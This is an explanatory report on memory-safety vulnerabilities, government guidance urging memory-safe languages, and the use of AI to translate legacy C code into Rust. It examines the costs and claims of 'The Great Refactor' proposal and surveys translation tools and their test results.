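# Memory safety and proposals to use AI to rewrite insecure legacy code

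## What is memory safety, and what do memory-safe languages prevent?

Memory safety means that a program accesses memory only within its allocated bounds and only while that memory is still in use. C and C++, the languages behind most operating systems, web browsers and encryption software, rely on the programmer to ensure this. A mistake may let an attacker read passwords from a server or take control of it. Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Java and Go prevent most of these errors by default, and US government agencies have for some years urged software makers to adopt them. Much of the world's critical code was written before that advice, so in August 2025 Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry proposed "The Great Refactor", an effort to use AI to translate 100 million lines of it into Rust.

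### How a program uses memory

A computer's memory is in effect a long row of numbered bytes. A running program keeps its data there in blocks, perhaps 16 bytes for a user's name and several thousand for an image. Some blocks belong to a single function and last only until it finishes. The program requests others when it needs them and gives them back when it is done. A C program finds a block through a pointer, which is the number of the block's first byte. The pointer doesn't record how long the block is or whether the program has already given it back, so the programmer has to keep track of both.

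*The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023), a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, compares the resulting errors to asking for item 11, or item -1, from a list of ten items. C does not block the request, so the program gets whatever is at that location in memory.

A buffer overflow is a read or write past the end of a block of memory. An overflowing read can leak secrets, and an overflowing write can corrupt neighbouring data, including the data that determines which instructions run next. A use-after-free occurs when a program frees a block but keeps the old pointer and uses it again. By then the block may hold something else. If the program expects to find a function's address there, and an attacker has filled the block with an address they chose, the attacker controls what code runs.

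### Heartbleed

Heartbleed, the best-known buffer overflow of this century, became public in April 2014. The bug was in OpenSSL, a C library that many web servers use to encrypt connections. *CISA and NSA Call for Shift to Memory Safe Languages* (Breaker Rolfe, 2025) repeats the agencies' figure of 800,000 affected websites.

The bug was in a minor feature called the heartbeat. To check that a connection is still alive, one computer sends a short message and the other sends the same message back. The request contains the message and, in front of it, a two-byte number stating how long the message is. Stripped to its essentials, the server's code did this:

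```c
/* request: 1 byte type, 2 bytes stated length, then the message */
unsigned int stated = (request[1] << 8) | request[2];
unsigned char *reply = malloc(3 + stated);
memcpy(reply + 3, request + 3, stated);
send_reply(reply, 3 + stated);
```

The fourth line copies `stated` bytes from the request into the reply. The code never compares `stated` with the number of bytes that actually arrived. An attacker could send a four-byte message and state a length of 65,535, the largest number that fits in two bytes. The server then copied the four bytes, along with whatever followed them in memory, and sent it all back. That could include other users' passwords or the server's private encryption key. The attacker could repeat the request as often as they liked without leaving a trace in ordinary server logs. The fix was to compare the two lengths and drop any request where the stated one was too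 long.

A Rust programmer could make the same mistake:

```rust
let stated = u16::from_be_bytes([request[1], request[2]]) as usize;
reply.extend_from_slice(&request[3..3 + stated]);
```

Here `request` is a slice, a pointer stored with its length. Before copying, the program compares the end of the requested range with that length. The attacker's range ends at position 65,538, outside the 7-byte slice, so the program "panics", abandoning the task with an error message and sending nothing. The attacker may have interrupted a connection, or the whole service if the server is badly built, but has learned no secrets.

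This protection would not help if the programmer had reused one large block for every request and passed all of it along as `request`. The bytes left over from earlier requests would then lie within bounds, and Rust would copy them without an error.

### What Rust checks before the program runs, and what it checks after

The bounds check in the example has to happen at run time, because nobody knows what length an attacker will state until the request arrives. Use-after-free depends on how the program's own parts share data, which Rust can mostly check at compile time, when the compiler turns the source text into a runnable program.

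The rules for this go by the names of ownership and borrowing. Every piece of data has exactly one owner, and when the owner goes out of use the program releases the memory. Other parts of the program may borrow the data, either any number of them for reading or a single one for changing it. No borrower may keep its access longer than the data exists. Consider these four lines:

```rust
let name = String::from("alice");
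let alias = &name;      // borrow
drop(name);             // release the memory
println!("{alias}");    // use after release
```

The equivalent C compiles and may appear to work for years. The Rust compiler reports an error on the third line, because `alias` still borrows what `drop` would release, and produces no executable that could be attacked. The same rules prevent data races, in which two threads access the same data at once and at least one changes it.

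Some code cannot follow these rules. An operating system has to write to fixed hardware addresses, and a Rust program that calls a C library has to trust that library. Rust provides the keyword `unsafe` for such cases. Inside an unsafe block, the programmer may follow raw pointers, which are bare addresses as in C, and call functions whose safety the compiler cannot establish. The programmer is responsible for the safety of those operations. Even there, the compiler still enforces the borrowing rules on ordinary references, and ordinary indexing still has its bounds checks. CISA advises developers to avoid the keyword. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, a report from Google's Android team, considers a ban unworkable in an operating system and reports that about 4% of Android's Rust code is inside unsafe blocks.

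Many serious bugs have nothing to do with memory. A Rust program can fail to check a password or grant a user the wrong permissions. CISA and FBI's *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025) lists exceptionally risky habits among software makers. Besides the use of memory-unsafe languages, they include default passwords, secret keys left in source code, and database queries that contain a user's raw input. Rust has no built-in remedy for the last three. It also doesn't prevent every crash, and in its usual release settings, a sum too large for its type silently wraps around.

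Garbage-collected languages such as Java, Go and Python take a different approach to memory safety. Their runtime finds blocks of memory that the program can no longer reach and reclaims them, so the programmer never releases memory by hand. This uses extra memory and occasionally pauses the program. Most applications can tolerate that, but it makes these languages less suitable for firmware, operating-system kernels and other software usually written in C.

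### Where the 70% figure comes from

Advocates of memory-safe languages often say that about 70% of vulnerabilities are memory errors. (A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can exploit; publicly catalogued ones receive a CVE number.) CISA lists four sources for this figure. Microsoft found that about 70% of the CVEs in its products from 2006 to 2018 were memory errors. Google's Chromium project, which develops the code base of the Chrome browser, found about the same share. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, analyzed 34 critical or high-severity bugs and attributed 32 of them to memory errors. Project Zero, a team of security researchers at Google, found that memory errors made up 67% of the zero-day vulnerabilities of 2021, which are flaws that attackers began using before the maker had a fix ready.

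Microsoft, Chromium and Mozilla all counted bugs in very large bodies of code, most of it C and C++, so it is unsurprising that memory errors dominate. An online shop written in Java or Python has hardly any memory errors of its own, although the operating system underneath it may have plenty. Mozilla's sample is also small and includes only severe bugs, which raises the share because memory errors tend to be more severe than others. Project Zero's sample reflects which bugs attackers prefer to use. The 70% figure therefore describes large C and C++ projects reasonably well, but software as a whole poorly. Because it is only a share, it also can't be used to work out how many memory errors a given program contains.

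Still, the number is striking for companies that had spent decades fighting this problem. They fuzz their code, feeding it many generated inputs until something crashes. Operating systems shuffle the layout of memory at every start so that attackers cannot predict where anything is, and browsers confine risky components to sandboxes with few privileges. CISA finds each of these measures useful but incomplete, because fuzzing misses bugs, attackers trick programs into leaking their memory layout, and researchers regularly find ways out of sandboxes. Hardware protection may do better. The chip designer Arm has a feature that tags each block of memory and raises an error when a pointer's tag does not match, which reduces performance by an estimated 1 to 2%. In 2023 such protection was not yet widely available.

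### What CISA and NSA ask for

In December 2023 CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the cybersecurity authorities of Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and New Zealand asked every software manufacturer to publish a "memory safe roadmap". CISA describes this as a plan with dated phases, a named senior executive responsible for it, and a date after which the company will write new code only in memory-safe languages.

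The agencies were cautious about existing code. They advised companies to begin with new and smaller projects, then perhaps rewrite one self-contained component, run the old and new versions side by side, and retire the old one once the outputs consistently match. They said code that handles users' data, secret keys or network connections should come early. If a team cannot replace a program, it can put a wrapper around it, written in a safe language, that checks the size of every input. The agencies also expected that nobody would rewrite all the widely used C libraries soon, so most developers would have to mix safe and unsafe languages, with weaker guarantees wherever data crosses between them.

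CISA and the FBI took a sharper tone in their nonbinding list of bad practices, first published in October 2024 and revised in January 2025. They called it "dangerous" to start new product lines for critical infrastructure in C or C++ when a memory-safe alternative is readily available. They also asked manufacturers to publish memory-safety roadmaps by the end of 2025, but exempted products whose support will end before 2030.

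On June 24, 2025, CISA and NSA followed with a joint guide, *Memory Safe Languages: Reducing Vulnerabilities in Modern Software Development*. CISA's *New Guidance Released for Reducing Memory-Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) calls these languages "the most comprehensive mitigation" for this class of bug, but the guide allows for other approaches. According to NSA's press release (2025), organizations should consider whether adoption is practical for them, and adoption does not require a complete rewrite. They can connect new memory-safe code to existing code, and where a switch is not feasible they can make their C or C++ safer by other means. CPO Magazine's *New CISA/NSA Joint Report Reiterates Call for Memory-Safe Languages* adds that the agencies regard full rewrites as often impractical and would limit them to high-risk components. The guide also asks developers to recognize "where non-MSLs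 remain practical necessities" (MSL stands for memory-safe language), as quoted in ITPro's *Want to build more secure software?*

Federal policy on secure software has since loosened. An executive order of June 2025 withdrew large parts of an earlier cybersecurity order, according to the law firm Wiley's *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach*. Suppliers to the government had also attested on a form that they develop software securely. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), a memo from the White House budget office (OMB), made that form optional. The form covered secure development in general, and the memory-safety guidance had always been voluntary, so the memo removed no duty to adopt Rust. It did weaken one of the few ways the government could press suppliers on security.

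Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, who together led CISA's Secure by Design initiative, have continued that work outside government, founding a non-profit in November 2026. In *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, Zabierek and Lord (2026) argue that the defects AI tools are now finding belong to the same classes that topped the lists twenty years ago, and that software makers should be responsible for them, rather than the customers who install the patches.

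### The evidence from Android

Android, Google's phone operating system, has the most complete public record of a large project changing programming languages. Around 2019, the Android team began moving new development to memory-safe languages, using Rust for low-level code and Java and Kotlin for much of the rest. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) reports that memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. According to Vander Stoep, the share first fell below 20% in 2025.

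The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities fell along with their share, so the falling share wasn't simply the result of other kinds of bugs multiplying. The number rose slightly in 2023, and Google projected 36 for the whole of 2024. The team was also working on the safety of its old code during these years, which may explain some of the decline.

The surprising part is that most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. The team had left it largely alone and changed only what it wrote next. Google explains the result with an observation about age: vulnerabilities in a given stretch of code become rarer over time, because people find and fix them, and the decline is roughly exponential. If D₀ is the vulnerability density of new code (the number of vulnerabilities per million lines, say) and L the average lifetime of a vulnerability in years, the density after t years is

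D(t) = D₀ · e^(−t/L)

Vulnerabilities in Android and Chromium have an average lifetime of about 2.5 years, so five-year-old code has a vulnerability density about 7.4 (e²) times lower than new code. A 2022 study of open-source projects by Alexopoulos and colleagues, which Google cites, found longer lifetimes. Its results give a ratio of 3.4, which corresponds to an average lifetime of about four years. With either estimate, most vulnerabilities are in new or recently modified code.

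Google also simulated a code base that doubles in size every six years while its new code shifts to memory-safe languages over ten years. The amount of unsafe code kept growing for a while, but memory-safety vulnerabilities fell sharply because a shrinking share of that code was new.

This argument's weakness is that researchers can measure the lifetime only of vulnerabilities that somebody has found. Code that nobody examines generates no reports, so in the data it looks like code that has become safe. The exponential curve is well supported for code under constant scrutiny, such as Android's. It is much less certain for a neglected library with one volunteer maintainer, or when a new search method finds vulnerabilities that earlier methods missed.

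Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 for its C and C++. The Rust estimate is based on a single bug in roughly 5 million lines, a buffer overflow in unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, an image-decoding library. The team caught it before any public release. If it had shipped, it would only have caused a crash on devices that use Android's memory allocator, because the allocator surrounds large blocks with inaccessible memory.

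A rate based on one bug is uncertain, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters. By the usual statistics for rare events, one bug in 5 million lines is compatible with a true density of up to about 1.1 per million, which is still some 900 times below the C and C++ figure. A bigger concern is whether the two figures are comparable. The Rust code is young, so people have had less time to find its bugs than those in the C and C++ code. Given Google's own figure of 2.5 years for the average lifetime of a bug, half of the Rust bugs or somewhat more might still be undiscovered, but that share would have to be 999 in every 1,000 to close the gap. The programmers were also writing new components in Rust, with modern tools and reviewers who closely examined every unsafe block, so the density may not carry over to Rust that a machine has derived from old C.

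Vander Stoep also found that Android's developers had to roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as comparable C++ changes, and that Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review.

Google concludes from this that there is no need to rewrite all existing unsafe code, and that rewriting code brings less benefit the older the code is. The company would rather fund work on making Rust and C++ work together, and gave the Rust Foundation $1 million for that purpose in 2024. Vander Stoep (2025), in *A practical guide to transitioning to MSLs*, likewise holds that large gains do not require "daunting multi-year rewrites". Google makes exceptions for code that is directly exposed to attackers. Chromium has replaced its parsers for PNG images, web fonts and the JSON data format with new ones in Rust, since all of them handle files from untrusted sources.

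## What does The Great Refactor propose, and do its figures hold up?

*The Great Refactor*, an essay by Bradley and Sastry, claims that software security is short of labour. Engineers know how to rewrite code in a safer language, find and fix vulnerabilities, and prove that a program does what it should, but this work takes skilled people, and many open-source projects cannot pay for them. Converting even a moderately sized C program to Rust by hand typically takes several person-years. AI can now do much of this work cheaply, so the essay proposes spending about $100 million to do it at scale. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, published the essay on August 11, 2025, in a collection of 16 projects meant to prepare the country for advanced AI.

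### Why companies have not done it already

A company has good reason to secure its own code. But when thousands of companies use the same library, each can wait for another to pay to secure it, and the volunteers who maintain it have little time or money for security. Bradley and Sastry conclude that the market will not fix such libraries by itself.

Events since then partly contradict this. Google's security team used AI to replace giflib, a shared C library for GIF images, with a Rust version, according to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026). In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites, a joint effort in which companies contribute engineers and money to fix vulnerabilities in critical open-source software. Akrites patches code rather than rewriting it, but it addresses the same coordination problem. Large companies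 evidently will work on shared code they depend on themselves, so the case for public money is strongest for libraries that none of them has noticed.

Charitable funding for this work is small by comparison. Prossimo, a project of the non-profit Internet Security Research Group, produces memory-safe replacements for widely used software. *Four Years of Momentum* (Weber-Mendez and Gran, 2026) announced a $100,000 grant to Prossimo for 2026, a thousandth of what The Great Refactor would cost.

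### From choosing libraries to winning users

The organization would first choose which libraries to translate, based on how widely each is used, how well it is maintained, how much security depends on it and how hard it would be to translate. Bradley and Sastry suggest starting with parsers, network protocols and system utilities. Their ideal library has few maintenance resources but enough tests to check a translation against. But a library with one overworked volunteer seldom has a thorough test suite, so somebody would often have to write the tests first.

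The Great Refactor expects the translation itself to need little new research. It advises against building elaborate special-purpose tools, since general AI models will probably improve enough to make them unnecessary. Older converters reproduce C almost line by line, but the proposal calls for AI to reorganize the code into idiomatic Rust, written the way Rust programmers would write it. The result should be easier to maintain, but it is harder to check because reviewers can match fewer of its parts one-to-one with the original.

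Validation would combine tests, fuzzing and an automated system for judging whether the old and new libraries behave identically. Human experts would then review the output. The Great Refactor acknowledges that even extensive tests may not establish that the libraries behave identically. It suggests that the "discriminator-generator gap", the finding that AI models can be better at evaluating an answer than at producing one, could help. But a model that is better at spotting bugs than at avoiding them may still miss a serious one.

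The last step is to get the new versions adopted. Staff would work with each library's maintainers and main users, supply migration tools and documentation, and try to persuade Linux distributors to switch. Bradley and Sastry would measure success partly by how many users move to the new versions. They acknowledge that many C maintainers don't know Rust and that operators of critical infrastructure often run outdated software because they fear updates will cause disruptions. They also hope the Rust code will later serve as a basis for formal verification, which mathematically proves that a program meets its specification.

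### A temporary non-profit

The Great Refactor proposes giving the job to a focused research organization (FRO), a non-profit set up for a limited time to reach one technical goal, such as FutureHouse or the Lean FRO. The authors also considered a new team inside government, a federally funded research centre and another project at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which already funds research on C-to-Rust translation through its TRACTOR program. They preferred an FRO because it could recruit more easily as an independent body, accept private money, and change direction as AI improves.

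The drawback is that an FRO closes, while a library needs maintenance for as long as people use it. Bradley and Sastry include long-term sustainability among their measures of success, but their budget, including its grants to maintainers, ends after five years.

The Great Refactor proposes that the US government set up an advisory board with members from NSA, CISA, the Defense Department and industry, and change procurement guidelines so that agencies favour memory-safe software. Procurement has since become a less effective way to promote secure software. For example, the White House budget office has made the secure-development form optional.

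The Great Refactor is inconsistent about how much the government should pay. Its summary asks the government for $100 million. Its detailed recommendations ask DARPA, the National Science Foundation or a new interagency initiative for $50–75 million over five years, and companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon for 30–40% of the total. If companies paid that share of the budget, the government would pay $59–69 million, which is within the detailed range, so the summary overstates the federal contribution. In return, the companies would get early access to the translated libraries, which is an odd reward because the project is meant to protect everyone who uses them.

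### The $98 million budget

| Item | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| 43 staff, including benefits and taxes | $69.9 million |
| Grants to open-source maintainers | $10 million |
| Rent, insurance, legal costs, travel and other administration | $8.25 million |
| AI services | $5 million |
| Outside security testing and bug bounties | $5 million |
| **Total** | **$98.15 million** |

The largest group of staff would be 15 Rust engineers, at $200,000 a year each, who would validate the translations. The project would also employ five AI engineers, five security engineers, three formal verification experts, and 15 people for infrastructure, developer relations, and management.

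The Great Refactor's budget comes to about $1 a line for 100 million lines, including 5 cents for AI. The AI allowance looks sufficient, because Momeu (2026), in *I Spent $174 Transpiling 12 Open-Source C Projects (28K Lines) to Rust*, paid about 0.6 cents a line.

The staffing allowance is much tighter. Fifteen engineers working 250 days a year for five years provide 18,750 working days, so each would have to validate about 5,300 lines a day, or 11 lines a minute for eight hours. If the security engineers and verification experts also spent all their time validating code, each person would still have to validate about 3,500 lines a day.

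If an engineer can instead properly review 500 lines a day, the 15 engineers would get through about 9% of the code in five years. Reviewing all of it would take 800 engineer-years and cost $224 million at the proposal's salaries and overheads, more than twice the budget. Bradley and Sastry write that human review has replaced translation as the main bottleneck. Their budget is workable only if automated validation of the code becomes reliable enough that people don't need to review most of it.

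The target date is "before 2030", but a five-year project that started on the day of publication would have ended in August 2030. One that started in January 2027 would have three years to meet the target, and each Rust engineer would need to validate about 8,900 lines a day.

The project would also have few staff working on adoption. If the average library had 50,000 lines, an illustrative figure, the project would cover 2,000 libraries. Each of the five developer-relations staff would have to persuade the maintainers and users of 80 libraries a year. The $10 million in grants would average $5,000 per library if split among all of them, though The Great Refactor proposes grants for only some. A target of 10 million lines would fit this budget far better than 100 million.

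### Where the $2 billion comes from

Bradley and Sastry estimate that securing 100 million lines would save about $2 billion. They give four assumptions: an exploited incident costs $4.8 million on average, attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities, fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000, and 70% of vulnerabilities are memory errors. They give neither the formula nor the number of vulnerabilities, so the following is a reconstruction. The expected cost of one vulnerability would be

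0.005 × $4,800,000 + $3,000 = $27,000

With N vulnerabilities in the 100 million lines, of which translation removes the 70% that are memory errors, the saving is

N × 0.70 × $27,000

For this to equal $2 billion, N must be about 106,000, or roughly one vulnerability per 1,000 lines. Exactly one per 1,000 gives $1.89 billion, which rounds to the published figure, so the authors probably used a similar rate.

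The table shows how the saving changes with two of the assumptions, keeping N at 106,000.

| Chance of exploitation | 70% memory errors | 50% memory errors | 25% memory errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $3.8 billion | $2.7 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 0.5% | $2.0 billion | $1.4 billion | $710 million |
| 0.1% | $580 million | $410 million | $210 million |
| 0.01% | $260 million | $180 million | $90 million |

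The saving is proportional to the share of memory errors. It falls more slowly than the chance of exploitation, because each error still costs $3,000 to repair even if attackers exploit nothing. At a 70% share, avoided repairs alone account for $222 million of the saving, but only if somebody would otherwise have found and fixed all 74,000 memory errors. Without the repair costs, a 0.01% chance of exploitation gives a saving of $36 million, well below the project's budget.

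The number of vulnerabilities is at least as uncertain. The reconstruction implies about 0.7 memory errors per 1,000 lines, not far from the historical figure of one per 1,000 for Android's C and C++. But a historical density includes vulnerabilities that have already been fixed, and translation can save money only on those that remain. If new code has one vulnerability per 1,000 lines, the two rates of decline that Google considered would reduce the $2 billion to between $270 million and $590 million for five-year-old code. For ten-year-old code, the range would be about $37 million to $173 million, so the project might not recover its cost. However, the project targets neglected libraries, which may hold more undiscovered bugs than these rates predict.

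The incident cost, however, may be too low. A loss of $4.8 million is plausible for a break-in at one company, but attackers can use a flaw in a shared library against thousands. Bradley and Sastry put the cost of cleaning up after Heartbleed at $500 million or more, about a hundred times their average. Preventing one such bug would repay the budget five times over. This is a better argument for the project than the $2 billion estimate because it doesn't depend on knowing how many vulnerabilities the code contains. It still depends on users installing the Rust versions. The $2 billion estimate doesn't account for users who stay with the C code, or for new bugs that the translation introduces.

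### The attacks used as examples

Several past attacks that the essay cites are poor examples of what the project would prevent. It names Slammer, WannaCry and Heartbleed as costly results of memory errors. Slammer spread through Microsoft's SQL Server and WannaCry through Windows, and neither product is an open-source library that the FRO could have translated. The essay also cites the 2021 vulnerability in Log4j, a logging library written in Java, which is already a memory-safe language. Bradley and Sastry concede in a note that this was not a memory-safety bug and say they chose it to show how few people maintain important software.

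A table in the longer version of the essay lists four memory-safety vulnerabilities. Heartbleed is correctly included, and the entries for Dnsmasq, a small network server found in many home routers, and BlueZ, the Bluetooth software in Linux, describe buffer overflows. The fourth entry, for the mail server Exim, gives the catalogue number CVE-2019-10149 and describes the bug as a heap overflow, which is a buffer overflow in memory that a program has requested while running.

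Qualys, which discovered the vulnerability, described it differently. *The Return of the WIZard* (2019) explains that an attacker could make Exim run any command they chose with full administrator rights, without any memory corruption. CIRCL's *CVE-2019-10149 (GCVE-0-2019-10149)*, which reproduces CISA's catalogue entry, attributes the vulnerability to improper validation of the recipient's address. A faithful translation into Rust would have kept it. The table's entry adds "and later" after the CVE number, so the authors may have had another Exim bug in mind as well.

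The error does not affect the budget or the savings estimate, but it shows how easily a count of serious attacks on C programs can be mistaken for a count of memory errors.

### Progress since publication

The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum reported on the proposal in early 2026. In alexmorgan's *Great Refactor Initiative*, a blog post summarizing that report, Bradley predicts that within five years anyone who wants a Rust version of a major library will be able to make one. Two other interviewees were more concerned about code quality. Wallach, a program manager at DARPA, asked whether the code would look like the work of a skilled Rust programmer. Triplett expected AI translations to be harder for people to maintain than manual ones. If Triplett is right, the project could leave volunteers with safer libraries that they are less able to maintain, which would undermine its aim of getting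 them adopted.

The project still lacked the $100 million at that point, according to daily.dev's summary of the same article. In a January 2026 call for further project proposals, IFP (2026) reported that Bradley had obtained grants from IFP and other philanthropic funders "to explore founding a nonprofit" that would eliminate memory-safety vulnerabilities in open-source code and critical infrastructure, but did not state the amounts. By early December 2026, neither the launch of such an organization nor any government funding for it had come to light.

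## How does AI translate a codebase into Rust, and how good are the results?

AI systems can now turn C programs of more than 100,000 lines into Rust that compiles, sometimes for a few cents a line. It is harder to establish that the Rust program does what the C program did. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) examined the published output of eleven AI translators and found errors in every translator's work.

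### What a C pointer leaves out

A C pointer does not record how long its data is, which part of the program owns it, or which other parts may change it. Safe Rust needs this information, so a translator has to infer it from how the rest of the program uses the pointer.

Even a function that swaps two integers raises the problem:

```c
void swap(int *a, int *b) {
    int t = *a;
    *a = *b;
    *b = t;
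}
```

C2Rust, the best-known rule-based translator, converts C into Rust one construct at a time. Its version looks roughly like this:

```rust
unsafe extern "C" fn swap(a: *mut i32, b: *mut i32) {
    let t = *a;
    *a = *b;
    *b = t;
}
```

The `*mut` pointers are raw pointers, so the function has to be unsafe. If a caller passes a pointer to memory the program has already freed, this version corrupts memory just as the C version did. C2Rust cannot produce a safer version from the function alone, because nothing in it rules out a null pointer, a freed block or two pointers to the same integer.

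The safe version has the same three lines in its body and a different first line:

```rust
fn swap(a: &mut i32, b: &mut i32)
```

Each `&mut` parameter in the Rust version of `swap` is an exclusive, mutable borrow, so every caller must pass two separate integers that both still exist. C accepts `swap(&x, &x)`, which does nothing, but the Rust compiler rejects the equivalent. It also rejects `swap(&mut v[i], &mut v[j])` for two elements of one array, because it cannot verify that `i` and `j` differ. The translator has to write `v.swap(i, j)` instead, so making one small function safe can require changing code throughout the program.

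*Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust* (2026) compared several translators on whole repositories. C2Rust's output compiled every time but kept most of the C-style constructs and was heavily unsafe. In *Translating C to Rust*, Larson (2025) proposes using this output as a baseline for testing later, safer rewrites.

### The AI method and its checks

An AI model can read the callers, comments and variable names and make an informed guess about what a pointer is for. Because the guess may be wrong, most systems surround the model with conventional tools:

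1. Software maps which functions and data structures depend on which others.
2. The model translates one piece at a time, usually starting with those that depend on nothing else. It sees the C code, the Rust it has already written, and examples of how the program uses the piece.
3. The compiler checks the result, and the model gets any error messages back and tries again.
4. The system runs the project's old tests on the new code. If the tests are in C, it first adds a wrapper that lets C programs call the Rust.
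5. Differential fuzzing feeds the same generated inputs to both versions and compares the outputs.
6. People, other AI models or both review the code.

If translated code compiles, the code outside unsafe blocks is memory-safe, but a function can compile even when its real work is missing. *SpeC2Rust* (2026) reports an experiment that left out the step of writing a specification of the project before translation. Seven of the eight test projects still compiled, but the translations passed only 25% of the tests on average.

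Tests miss cases that nobody thought of, and *RustAssure* (2025) points out that they do not run large parts of complex applications. *ORBIT* (2026) found that ordinary coding agents translating a project on their own produce incomplete programs that look correct by the usual build and test measures.

Differential fuzzing tries far more inputs, but it may never generate a rare input that exposes a bug. Some differences it finds between the programs' outputs are harmless, such as different numerical values for a memory address. If an input triggers a memory error in the C program, the C standard doesn't define a correct result to compare against.

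The test setup can hide a bug too. Runtime Verification, a company that specializes in formal proofs, rewrote a parser from the Linux kernel. The original had a vulnerability in which one pass over the data counted how much memory to set aside and the next wrote more than that. The company kept both passes in its tests, because if it had simply given the parser a large block of memory, the overflow couldn't have happened and the tests would have missed the bug.

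Reviewers can catch mistakes that no test covers, if they have time to read the code. At AI speeds they often don't.

### TRACTOR and Intel's IDEAS

Several teams take part in DARPA's TRACTOR program, short for "Translating All C to Rust". One $5 million award went to researchers at four universities, according to *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025). Intel's entry is an open-source tool called IDEAS, which *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes in detail.

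IDEAS gives the model little freedom. Conventional software chooses the next piece and assembles the model's input, and a line at the top of every Rust module makes the compiler reject any unsafe block. The wrappers that let C programs call the Rust code are separate and contain unsafe code. Removing them leaves a fully safe program, but C programs can no longer call it. This matters for The Great Refactor because many programs that use C libraries are themselves written in C and would need the wrappers for years.

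On 80 DARPA test projects of 150 to 3,000 lines each, IDEAS produced translations that passed every test for 75 projects with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and for 70 with GPT-5.4. When IDEAS had no test results to learn from during translation, those numbers fell to 73 and 63.

Intel also tried a much larger program, the command-line example of libgit2, a library for the version-control system Git, with about 112,000 lines of C. The researchers withheld its tests to see how much repair the output would need. IDEAS translated about 4,600 functions, data structures and variables at about 55 cents each, or $2,500 in all. The result compiled and contained no unsafe blocks. `git help` worked, but `git blame`, which lists who last changed each line of a file, crashed immediately.

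One cause was that the program compared two addresses instead of the data stored at them. The model had also left file functions empty. Repairs with an AI assistant took eight person-hours and another $6.50. Afterwards, the official benchmark script ran without crashing, and `git blame` gave identical output on Git's own source code. That is impressively cheap, although one benchmark and one command test only part of such a library.

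Neglected libraries often lack tests. In another Intel experiment, Arvinte and Cornelius asked Claude Mythos Preview to write tests for 68 small C libraries. On average, the tests covered 88% of the branches in the code and cost $13 per library. They were as effective as expert-written tests at guiding translation. The largest project had only 3,500 lines, and the researchers consider extending the method to millions of lines an open problem.

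### Success rates and a re-test

According to Larson, the best model on CRUST-Bench, a set of 100 C projects, solved 15% of the tasks at the first attempt and 37% after repairs in spring 2025. A year later, *ORBIT* reported a 91.7% test success rate on 24 programs derived from that benchmark, most of them over 1,000 lines, compared with 20.8% for C2Rust. ORBIT also passed 9 of the 13 hardest programs in a TRACTOR set. *ReCodeAgent* (2026) translates whole repositories between several pairs of languages, and its translations passed 86.5% of the developers' tests.

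Each of these rates depends on the tests used to measure it. Hassnain ran the original C and the published Rust on newly generated inputs, and counted a difference only where the C program's behaviour was well defined. The re-test found 160 defects in 126 translations, including 93 wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. The translators' own checks had approved 86 of the defective translations. For 81 of those, the published check had never compared the two programs on an input that would reveal the problem.

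One translation of the command `tail -c 3`, which should print the last three bytes of a file, printed the last three lines instead. In another system, the verification tool never reached the statement that compared the original program with its translation, so it approved everything it received. Hassnain tested 149 translations by ACTOR, a 2026 system that translates a DARPA test corpus, and found defects in 36, including 26 that ACTOR had counted as correct. Many of ACTOR's errors came from reading numbers. C's functions for this accept a leading space, as in " 12", but Rust's standard function does not.

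The true number of defects is probably higher. When Hassnain planted bugs in good translations, the re-test caught between 20% and 91% of them, depending on the system. However, several of the eleven systems date from 2024 and early 2025 and used weaker models than those now available. In the re-test, systems that compared complete outputs did reject the bad translations that their inputs exposed.

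Most of these defects would make a program unreliable but would not let an attacker take it over. A maintainer may still prefer C code that has worked for fifteen years to Rust code that reads numbers incorrectly.

### Google's giflib

Google's translation of giflib, the GIF library, was small and very heavily tested. *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* (何, 2026) reports that two Google engineers gave about 3,000 lines of C to the company's Gemini model and asked for Rust with the same external interface. They had to correct Gemini's handling of ownership and lifetimes by hand, especially where Rust and C meet.

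The engineers then decoded more than 30 million real GIF files with both versions and required the images to be bit-for-bit identical. They also ran 200 million rounds of fuzzing over six days. This turned up two faults in the original C. One was an edge case in decompression. The other, introduced by an earlier patch, was a write past the end of a block. An outside researcher later reported the second fault. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26740* (2026) lists its severity as 8.2 out of 10 and says it lets a remote attacker crash the program. Google's servers were already running the Rust version and were not vulnerable.

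The Rust code ran as fast as the C code. Google also removed the sandbox in which it had decoded images, which shortened the slowest responses. But without the sandbox, an error in unsafe code at the C interface could do more damage.

### Bun

The largest well-documented port is Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a browser, with over 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner wrote it in Zig, a newer language than C that also has programmers release memory by hand, and use-after-free bugs and memory leaks kept recurring. In May 2026 he used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to port all 535,496 lines to Rust in 11 days. Sumner (2026) discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and that the Bun team works there, so the main account of the port comes from the company that sells the model.

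Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide that matched Zig patterns to Rust ones. Claude instances then traced every field of every data structure to work out how long its data had to exist, which pointers don't record. After a trial on three files, the instances went through all 1,448. One instance wrote the Rust, two looked for mistakes, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewing instances saw only the changed code and were told to assume it was wrong. At the peak, 64 instances worked at once.

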